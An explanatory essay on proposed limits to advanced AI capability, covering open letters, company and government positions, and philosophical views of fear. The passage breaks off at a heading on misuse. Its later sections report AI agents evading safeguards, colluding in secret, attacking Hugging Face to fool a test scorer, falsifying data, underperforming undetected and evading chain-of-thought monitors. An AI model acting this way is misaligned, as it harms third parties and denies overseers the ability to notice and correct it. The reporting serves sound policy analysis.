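# Limits on advanced AI capability: how to tell a prudent limit from one driven by fear

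## What a limit on AI capability is and who is asking for one

A limit on AI capability is a rule that bars anyone from building or using an artificial intelligence (AI) system above a stated level of ability, or that caps how fast that ability may rise. Campaigners popularized the idea in 2023. By the end of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable systems, were also asking for limits. Nautilus reported late that year that the governments of the United States and China had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

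The laws that legislators have already passed require testing and disclosure, but they do not limit how capable a developer can make its next model or how fast it can do so. Business Standard reviewed the main ones after the companies' announcements of 30 November 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

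### The basic terms

Capability means what an AI system can do, regardless of whether its developer allows it or the system is inclined to do it. A chatbot that could write a working computer virus but refuses every request still has that capability. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

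Developers train a model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until it does well on a vast body of examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Proposed rules often use it as a proxy for capability because people can estimate it before there is a finished model to test.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Monitorability is how well people can tell, from a model's reasoning and actions, what it is doing and why. A model might be aligned but not monitorable if it pursues exactly what its users want by steps that no person can follow. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build more capable successors, in its full form without human involvement. Much of the recent argument about limits concerns recursive self-improvement, because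 human work would no longer set the speed of progress.

### Four kinds of limit

A fixed cap rules out AI systems above a set level of capability. The pause that campaigners requested in March 2023 would have been a temporary cap set at GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Developers could have gone on training anything weaker.

A conditional threshold is a measured level at which a duty, a stop or a review begins. The developer may pass it after meeting the condition. In an early example, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The authority would have inspected, audited and safety-tested any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and it could have restricted how widely the developer deployed the system. Projects well below that level would have needed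 no licences or audits.

A pace limit slows the growth of capability without setting a maximum. In the same post, OpenAI suggests that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. Such a rule would eventually allow a system of any strength, so the dispute is about timing.

A ban forbids a whole kind of system or activity. For instance, a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

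In practice these kinds overlap. A ban on superintelligence is a very high cap. A conditional threshold becomes a ban if no developer can pass its safety test, and a long enough waiting period has nearly the same effect. A human-relative limit is a cap set by what people can understand, monitor and correct, so it could rise as people get better at those things. It is therefore more useful to judge a proposal by what a developer would have to do, or stop doing, on the day the rule took effect than by the name its supporters give it.

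Limits also differ in their exit condition, the stated finding or date that loosens or ends them. One limit might last six months, and another might last until there is scientific consensus that a system is safe. The six months will pass, but the consensus may never come, which makes the second kind of limit much more restrictive than it appears.

### Building a model and using it

A limit can apply to building a model, using it inside the company that built it, or releasing it to others. These limits are easy to confuse because news reports use "pause" for all three.

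The clearest case of a limit only on building models is a proposal that more than two dozen researchers published in October 2026. Under it, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. Inference is the work a finished model does when it answers a question. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that such chips would run existing models efficiently but would be of no practical use for training new ones. The stop might last ten years, during which people could keep using existing models for both good and harmful purposes.

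A limit on release lets the developer train whatever it likes but requires it to hold back the result until it passes some test or some date arrives. This protects the public from misuse by customers but does little about harm that begins inside the developer's own network. Business Standard reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A limit on public release would not have covered that model.

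Some proposals restrict a single use. Anthropic's new waiting period, for example, keeps a finished frontier model out of research on more capable successors for 14 days and does not cover other uses.

### Three public statements

Of the many open letters about AI, three published between 2023 and 2026 did the most to make limits on AI a public issue, and their signatories asked for quite different things.

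The earliest is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Signatories called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

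Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May and later counted 31,810. Other signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Prize for computer science; Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The totals deserve some caution because the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledges that people maliciously added false names before the checks improved, and that some signatories did not agree with every part of the text.

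In the same FAQ, the organisers said they did not want to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. One objection was that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. They answered that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy, so the pause could apply to runs above some amount. Another objection was that other countries would catch up, and they answered that six months was too short for that. But they also conceded that the governance work they hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so the value of the pause depended on what it might lead to.

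The labs did not adopt it. Research continued, as the question-and-answer page *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes. The scale of later training suggests the letter did little to hold anyone back. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and co-author of the chip proposal, estimated in the Nautilus interview that OpenAI trained its later model GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

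The institute made a much larger demand on 22 October 2025, reported that day in Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In a single-sentence statement, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", with no fixed end date, until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports the step. More than 1,000 experts and public figures had signed around the launch, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, and the Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

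This coalition was politically broader than the one of 2023. Hardin (2026), in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton alongside the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Hardin also reports a poll that the institute released at the same time, in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". If he based this on that 5%, he overstated the result, since a person can decline to endorse unregulated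 development without having a view on a race.

The signatories disagree about what the statement calls for. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. Russell, quoted in the press release, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it could cause human extinction. The wording fits both readings, because the prohibition works as a conditional threshold if researchers can meet the two conditions within a few years and as a ban if they cannot.

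The definition of superintelligence is also open to dispute. Hardin's release describes it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Bloomberg Government describes it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". A system could meet the first definition and fall well short of the second, so lawmakers writing a prohibition would have to choose between them. The statement did not lead the United States or China to adopt a prohibition.

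Employees of the AI companies wrote the third text. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) has 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automated AI research, and that there is a real risk that capability will then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They add that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no means of coordinating a slowdown.

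Their request is modest compared with that diagnosis. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't specify when those means should be used. That wording allowed people with different views to sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who thinks the world is in a "deadly race", wants governments and companies to coordinate on slowing it now. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence Inc., warned that the measures must be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

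The letter carries weight because these signatories know the technology firsthand and a pace limit would apply to their own employers. They also have a stake in how any common rule treats their rivals, a point that opponents of a slowdown have stressed.

In September, one of the letter's signatories wrote its most visible follow-up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks has time to keep up. Altman and Musk endorsed the idea, but the US government did not. The agreement it made with the leading companies later that month covers their internal controls and outside auditors, but not the pacing tools the employees had asked for.

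### Where the parties stood in early December 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post on 30 November that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces the post in full.

Anthropic wanted AI development to slow down but not stop. On the same day, Amodei outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

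The US government relied on the companies to regulate themselves on a timetable, and none of their commitments caps AI capability or slows its growth. Officials met Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia on 3 December. According to the White House statement quoted in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies will have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also promised that by the end of December they would hire external auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls that monitor the alignment of their models. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) adds that an independent committee is to meet by the end of January to judge whether the companies are keeping to the agreement.

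*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported in September that China was pursuing its own AI governance. Like Washington, China had not agreed to slow development.

Legislators who want a ban thought the companies' proposals were too weak. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote in response to Amodei's outline.

Opponents of any slowdown, most prominently President Donald Trump, see AI as a contest with China that the United States has to win. Trump told reporters in September that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar reports that Trump and his allies dismiss the companies' safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. Trump disputes part of this, maintaining that he is not playing down the risk (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing as Trump insists he's not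 downplaying*).

Calling a proposed limit "overblown" is a different charge from calling it "self-serving". A company might profit from a wise rule, and a campaigner with nothing to gain might fear something that will not happen. The motives of the people asking for a limit and the number of signatures they collect therefore cannot determine whether to adopt it. The narrower question for each proposal is whether that particular limit is prudent, given its level, scope and exit condition.

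## When fear counts as a reason for a limit

People who argue about fear and AI often confuse three claims: that someone is afraid, that the fear fits a real danger, and that it justifies a particular rule. For example, an airline passenger may be terrified on a safe flight. If an engine is on fire, the terror fits the danger, but it still doesn't justify opening the door in mid-air.

People who aren't fearful by temperament can also support a limit. In a November 2026 post asking for limits on superintelligence, reproduced by NDTV Profit, Sam Altman wrote that he loves "technological acceleration" and that limits were "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

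Pointing to someone's fear does not refute their argument. If a researcher says a model is dangerous because of how it behaved in a test, other people can examine the test, and they will find the same thing whether the researcher was calm or frightened. If she offers no test and asks people to take her word for it, panic or a financial stake is a fair reason to discount what she says, but discounting her warning does not show that the model is safe.

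### Jack Clark and David Sacks

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the text of a speech he gave at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark said that people who look closely at AI find "true creatures". He called himself "deeply afraid" and did not estimate the probability of any disaster.

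Clark did give reasons, though some were stronger than others. In 2016, when he and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, they wrote about an AI agent that had learned to play a boat-racing video game by trying to raise its score. The agent never finished the race. It kept circling through the same high-scoring target, bouncing off walls and setting its boat on fire. The example shows how a system can do well on the measure its builders chose without doing what they wanted. It doesn't show how often this happens in a modern chatbot or how much damage results. Clark goes too far when he says there is no difference between the boat and a language model trained to be helpful.

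Clark also feared that AI systems would come to design their successors. He said AI had taken the first steps by improving "bits of the next AI" with growing autonomy, but that fully self-improving AI had not arrived. He also said he could not rule out that a future system would want a say in its own design. That establishes a possibility, but people can rule out very little about the future of any technology. The OpenAI model that got round its safeguards in September 2026 and reached the internet is better evidence for his general worry than anything in the speech, because the incident involved a current model and a real network.

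On 14 October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI "czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". His post quoted Clark, who had just shared the essay (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

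The charges of capture and fear-mongering concern only Anthropic's motives. The complaint about start-ups is more useful because it concerns the burden the rules impose, which even someone who shares Clark's fear has to address.

Clark did give readers some reason for suspicion when he told his audience that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" and that some crisis would surely come. But he did not ask for a cap on capability in the speech. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their platforms for harm to children and to mental health, and publish details about misaligned systems.

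The replies did little to bring the argument back to the technology, since whether Anthropic is on good terms with the White House has no bearing on whether its models are safe. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later the technology investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, and Amodei rejected the accusation and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

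A critic can dispute Clark's fear without discussing his employer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs, and rejects the idea that AI is a humanlike intelligence. If that is correct, Clark's fear is unwarranted, however sincere he is. Evidence about how AI systems behave can count for or against this view, but it has no bearing on a dispute about motives.

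### Sunstein on how fear distorts policy

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks fear often leads governments to adopt bad rules. In *Behind the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2005), a chapter of his book *Laws of Fear*, he lists five habits of mind that make people attend to some risks and overlook others, and says politicians and interest groups exploit them. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes the experiments behind this argument.

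One of the habits is probability neglect, in which people react to how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is. Sunstein relies on a study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid an experiment with a possible bad outcome. When the outcome was a $20 penalty, the median offer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of it and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When it was a short, painful electric shock, people offered $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, an increase of less than half for a shock that was 99 times as likely.

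Sunstein uses the result to explain why people overreact to unlikely dangers. It also implies that someone who worries roughly as much about a 1% chance of harm as about a 99% chance will do too little when the danger is likely.

Vivid cases distort judgment in a similar way. People judge an event more likely if they can easily think of an example, a tendency psychologists call the availability heuristic. Sunstein notes that purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then fall steadily as memories fade. He also cites research in which people offered more for flight insurance against "terrorism" than for insurance against all causes, which would also cover terrorism.

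People also overlook the risks that a remedy creates, a habit Sunstein calls system neglect. His examples include European limits on aflatoxin, a natural poison found in imported food that causes cancer. Regulators expected the limits to prevent about one death a year in the European Union, where 33,000 people a year died of liver cancer. World Bank economists estimated that the same limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the EU by 64%, a harm to farmers that a regulator who considered only the poison would have missed.

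The newsletter issue in which Clark published his speech contains a good AI example of all these habits. It described a study under a heading about AI making "bioweapons that evade DNA synthesis classifiers". Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for dangerous proteins. Researchers from Microsoft and several biosecurity and DNA companies used AI design tools to produce 76,080 variants of 72 such proteins, then tested whether the software would flag them. The software worked well on the natural proteins but missed some variants. Even after an update, no screening tool caught every variant that scored highly in computer predictions.

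The researchers measured a gap in the screening and did not make any of the proteins, so the result is little evidence of how likely an attack is, even though the word "bioweapons" brings one to mind. It is even weaker as an argument for capping frontier models, because the design tools were already freely available and a cap on the next large model would have left them in use. Clark himself expects the eventual defence to be an exceptionally large AI model that checks DNA orders, which a strict cap might stop anyone from building. The fear may well fit a real danger, but this study supports better screening much more than a capability limit.

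Sunstein's account has limits when applied to AI. The availability heuristic produces neglect as well as panic. Sunstein reports that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, so people could be underestimating the risk of one. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) bases its charge of overreaction partly on the premise that most very harmful events have tiny probabilities. That premise is reasonable for hazards with a long record, but the two sides disagree about what the probability is for a new kind of AI system.

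Sunstein accepts that governments needn't wait for certainty and that even a low risk can justify regulation. He thinks the facts support controls on greenhouse gases, and the publisher's description of his *Laws of Fear* says that he keeps a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks. A critical review, America's *Laws of Fear*, adds that scientists who favour early action on pollution agree that tobacco and alcohol are major killers, but don't see that as a reason to ignore more than 60,000 annual deaths in the United States from industrial toxins.

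### Jonas on what fear reveals

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) thought that modern technology called for more fear. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, English edition 1984), he proposed a "heuristics of fear", meaning the use of fear to find out what we value. He argued that people know what they don't want much sooner than what they want, and often recognise that they value a thing only when they imagine losing it. He concluded that moral philosophers should consult fears before wishes, as *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) explains.

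Jonas went further and gave bad forecasts priority over good ones. He thought the effects of modern technology spread across the world, accumulate and may be irreversible, so past experience is a poor guide to them. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his rule that no one may stake the existence or essence of humanity as a whole on a risky action.

Jonas called fear "an extremely useful first word" in the search for the good but denied that it was the last. Franzini Tibaldeo stresses that Jonas derived the duty to protect humanity from an argument about the value of life, that fear supplied a motive to act on that duty, and that Jonas did not want people to become too afraid to act.

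In an interview covered by Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman said, "I don't want to be a Labrador," meaning that he did not want people to lose their agency to more powerful AI. A Labrador with a kind owner is safe, healthy and well fed. A regulator counting deaths or lost income would find no harm in a human future like that, yet many people would hate it. Their reaction shows that they want to keep making decisions, inventing things and shaping their own future, which is the kind of discovery Jonas had in mind.

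It does not show which rule would protect those things. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were objecting to a gradual handover of control to AI. Companies under competitive pressure could hand over control to systems well below any proposed cap, and an extremely capable system might leave every important decision to people. The Labrador fear could therefore justify limiting which decisions AI may make without limiting how capable it may be. To justify a cap, OpenAI needs a further claim, which others can examine without sharing the fear. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes it from the company's blog post: even with perfect alignment, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

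Jonas raised the possibility that leaders might need a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood told for the public good, to stop an ecological crisis. Critics have accused him of favouring ecological dictatorship. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) defends him by reading these passages as warnings, meant to get people to change willingly before they have no choice. Even if this reading is right, a person who thinks fear does people good has a reason to exaggerate. That is a better argument for Sacks's suspicion than any he gave in his post, and it is also a reason to ask for evidence that does not depend on the speaker.

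Jonas's approach also makes it hard to tell when a warning was right. According to the summary of his essay *The Heuristics of Fear*, he hoped to be a "Cassandra in reverse", a prophet whose prophecy proves untrue because people believe it. If a government limits AI and no disaster follows, supporters will say the limit worked and opponents will say there was never any danger. Supporters therefore need to name in advance some evidence other than the absence of disaster, such as a demonstrated ability to monitor more capable systems.

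### Fears that drive the case against limits

Opponents of limits also have fears, such as the United States falling behind China. President Trump's remark that whoever wins with AI wins reflects this fear. The danger could be real, but people who fear it have to say what the country would lose. A few months' delay in selling chatbots is very different from a lasting military disadvantage. Sunstein's warnings apply here too, because a lost race is a vivid image, and people who believe their country is ahead will feel the loss of its lead more keenly than they would welcome an equal gain. Racing is also risky because it leaves less time to find faults in each new system.

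Fear of China is at most a reason to reject a limit that doesn't bind China too. Someone who would also reject a limit that China had accepted and inspectors could verify must have another reason.

This fear also exposes a weakness in Jonas's rule, which gives priority to the bad forecast. Some people worry about losing control to machines and others about living under the power of a rival state, and both worries reveal something worth protecting. Since each side has a bad forecast, the rule does not help us choose between them.

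The other fear is of missing what AI could do for people. The venture capital firm a16z says that developing and spreading AI is "a moral obligation" and "far from a risk that we should fear". Sunstein gives this view some support, finding that people notice losses more readily than gains they never receive. He argues that many of those who wanted to ban therapeutic cloning gave little thought to the patients it might have saved. But he also says that vivid pictures of good outcomes make people neglect probability just as frightening ones do, which partly explains why people buy lottery tickets.

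The benefits a16z lists include AI art, empathetic AI friends and medical chatbots that it considers "already more empathetic" than human professionals. A cap on future capability would not affect products that already exist. Opponents who cite lost benefits as an argument against a cap need to name something valuable that only a more capable model could provide.

### A working distinction

A limit on AI is fear-based when its supporters cannot answer even one of three questions: what harm it prevents, why it has to be this strict, and what evidence would justify loosening it. A limit is prudent when its supporters can answer all three and the answers hold up under examination. The distinction depends on the case for the limit, not on how frightened its proposer is. It is fair to judge a limit by the best case anyone has made for it, since otherwise one careless campaigner could discredit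 a good rule.

The harm has to be specific enough for people to work out whether the rule would affect it, as in "a model could break into outside computer networks during training" rather than "AI is dangerous." Explaining the strictness means saying why a weaker rule would not be enough. The evidence that would loosen the limit has to be possible to obtain. No experiment could prove that no AI system will ever cause serious harm, so a limit that requires such proof could never be loosened.

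By this standard, OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 is unfinished. It names a harm, the loss of human control over the future, and says the limits would loosen as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grow. But NDTV Profit reports that Altman left it to society to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, and called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter. Until someone sets that level, nobody can say whether the limit's strictness is justified.

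The 2023 letter did name a level, but it was simply that of OpenAI's newest model. The 2025 statement against superintelligence does not say how anyone would establish that scientists agree or that the public supports going ahead. Supporters could fill all of these gaps, which is one reason to ask about them rather than call the proposals hysterical.

One objection is that such a test favours people who can put numbers on their worries. AI companies employ staff who can produce a risk estimate, and they hold most of the data. A schoolteacher in Clark's wife's family told him about a nightmare in which she was stuck in traffic behind a robot car, honking and screaming, and could do nothing. She can't put a probability on her fear, and neither can a union worried about its members' jobs or a church worried about human dignity. Clark argued that AI experts should spend less time persuading the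 public of their own scenarios and more time listening to such people.

Demanding exact figures carries a real danger. In the early years of research on smoking, when the evidence was suggestive but not conclusive, such a demand would have helped the tobacco companies. Sunstein acknowledges that scientific doubt, some of it manufactured by those companies, held back a serious public health campaign.

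But the test requires reasons, and a reason need not include a number. "People would lose the power to overrule the system" describes a specific harm even if nobody can say how likely it is. Sunstein himself distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot, and accepts that planning for the worst case is sometimes sensible under uncertainty. A number can also seem more informative than it is. Someone who announces a 20% chance of catastrophe without explaining the figure tells the public little beyond how worried they are.

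If people lack numbers because a company is withholding the data, the company should have to publish it. That was Clark's own request, and it would help the schoolteacher and the union more than a lower standard of argument would. Whoever proposes the rule also has to answer the three questions, so the legislator who writes a limit on AI on the schoolteacher's behalf, not the schoolteacher herself, must explain what evidence would justify loosening it.

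## Name the harm and weigh the evidence for it

People who want to limit AI capability usually cite one of three harms: humans lose control of AI systems, someone uses AI in a cyber or biological attack, or AI changes too fast for safeguards to keep up. Each harm would result from a series of steps that starts with a more capable model. Some of these steps have already happened, some are inferred from tests or theory, and some are disputed. A cap on capability blocks the first step, so its supporters also need evidence that the later steps would follow.

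### Losing control of AI systems

For people to lose control, a model must be able to carry out long tasks and break into computer systems. It must use those abilities against the wishes of the people running it, and they must fail to notice in time. Finally, it must gain a position they can't remove it from and do serious damage from there. In July 2026, every step except the last happened at OpenAI.

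OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools) has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through shared internal software and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on its servers and reached private database records.

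The agents were trying to pass a test. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They already knew how to produce the right flags, but they wrongly believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Even so, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began soon joined in.

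The three investigators came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They traced a random sample of messages back to their senders and estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the agents' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also faked small entries as experiments in about 7% of the transcripts.

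The attack is much better established than the agents' motives. Hugging Face published its own timeline of the intrusion, but the account of why the agents acted depends on selected passages of reasoning and on an unreliable assistant. The investigators had also agreed with OpenAI on a fixed list of questions, which did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

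Nobody has shown that the agents gained control that people could not take back. Most of their runs ended abruptly on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, but the investigators did not examine that activity. A permanent loss of control remains an inference from these events. The incident also does not test OpenAI's claim that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control, because these agents were plainly not aligned.

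The test conditions limit what we can conclude about products on sale. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI believes the safeguards its public products had at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the incident is stronger evidence for isolating agents during development than for capping what a released model can do.

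The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a smaller incident the same month. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. It found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

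AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online. Because AISI has no model to sell, its report is less open to the suspicion that such incidents are stunts to advertise the developers' models. Some commentators raised that suspicion, and it is a fair one about a company's disclosures. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that AISI had not expected behaviour this severe.

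Later tests suggest how much the missing instructions could matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, summarises simulations in which AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. The clearer instructions removed nearly all of the attacks. Yet a rate of 0.4% would mean 40 attacks for every 10,000 agents, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands in July. The real rate could be quite different because Astra sometimes recognised that it was in a simulation.

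The evidence is also mixed on whether more capable models misbehave more. AISI found that Astra carried out these simulated attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. But when OpenAI reran 54,218 of its own past coding tasks, monitoring software flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo put little weight on its low figures for Astra, partly because in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at another, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test.

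### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

The evidence that people are losing the ability to notice misbehaviour is more direct. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers run a second AI system, a monitor, over this text to look for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI tested how often monitors caught misbehaviour when given only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. It reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for Astra.

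Astra's reasoning was less likely to reveal what it had done wrong. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it also sometimes completed sabotage tasks. It could do much harder work than earlier models without writing any reasoning, which would leave a monitor with only its actions to judge. Actions alone can be hard to interpret, because a model that fails a test on purpose may look the same as one that cannot pass it.

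OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI asked Astra to evade monitoring. They show that Astra can sometimes hide misbehaviour, but not that it tends to. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra conceals its reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks it can do without much written reasoning.

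Losing access to models' reasoning transcripts would still be serious. Ryan Greenblatt says in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* that a lack of transcripts would have "greatly undermined" the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*.

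The cause of the decline in the transparency of Astra's thoughts is disputed, and it affects whether a cap would help. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model repeat internal calculations without writing them down. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. OpenAI disputes reports that the technique made Astra's thoughts less transparent, and its researcher Tomek Korbak attributes the decline to the model becoming more intelligent. If he is right, a cap on capability would slow the decline, but if the design is the cause, a rule about designs could protect monitoring without limiting capability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

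In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that capability leads to loss of control. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They argue that businesses will not let AI make important decisions until it has proved reliable on lesser ones, and that familiar methods such as audits, restricted access and fail-safes can keep it under control.

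The July attack supports part of this view. The agents exploited poor isolation and credentials left exposed on the internet, both ordinary security failures with known remedies. But the argument holds only if an AI system has no power beyond what people choose to give it. OpenAI gave its agents no permission to enter Hugging Face, and they got in during a test, well before any business had to decide whether to trust them.

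### Misuse for cyber and biological attacks

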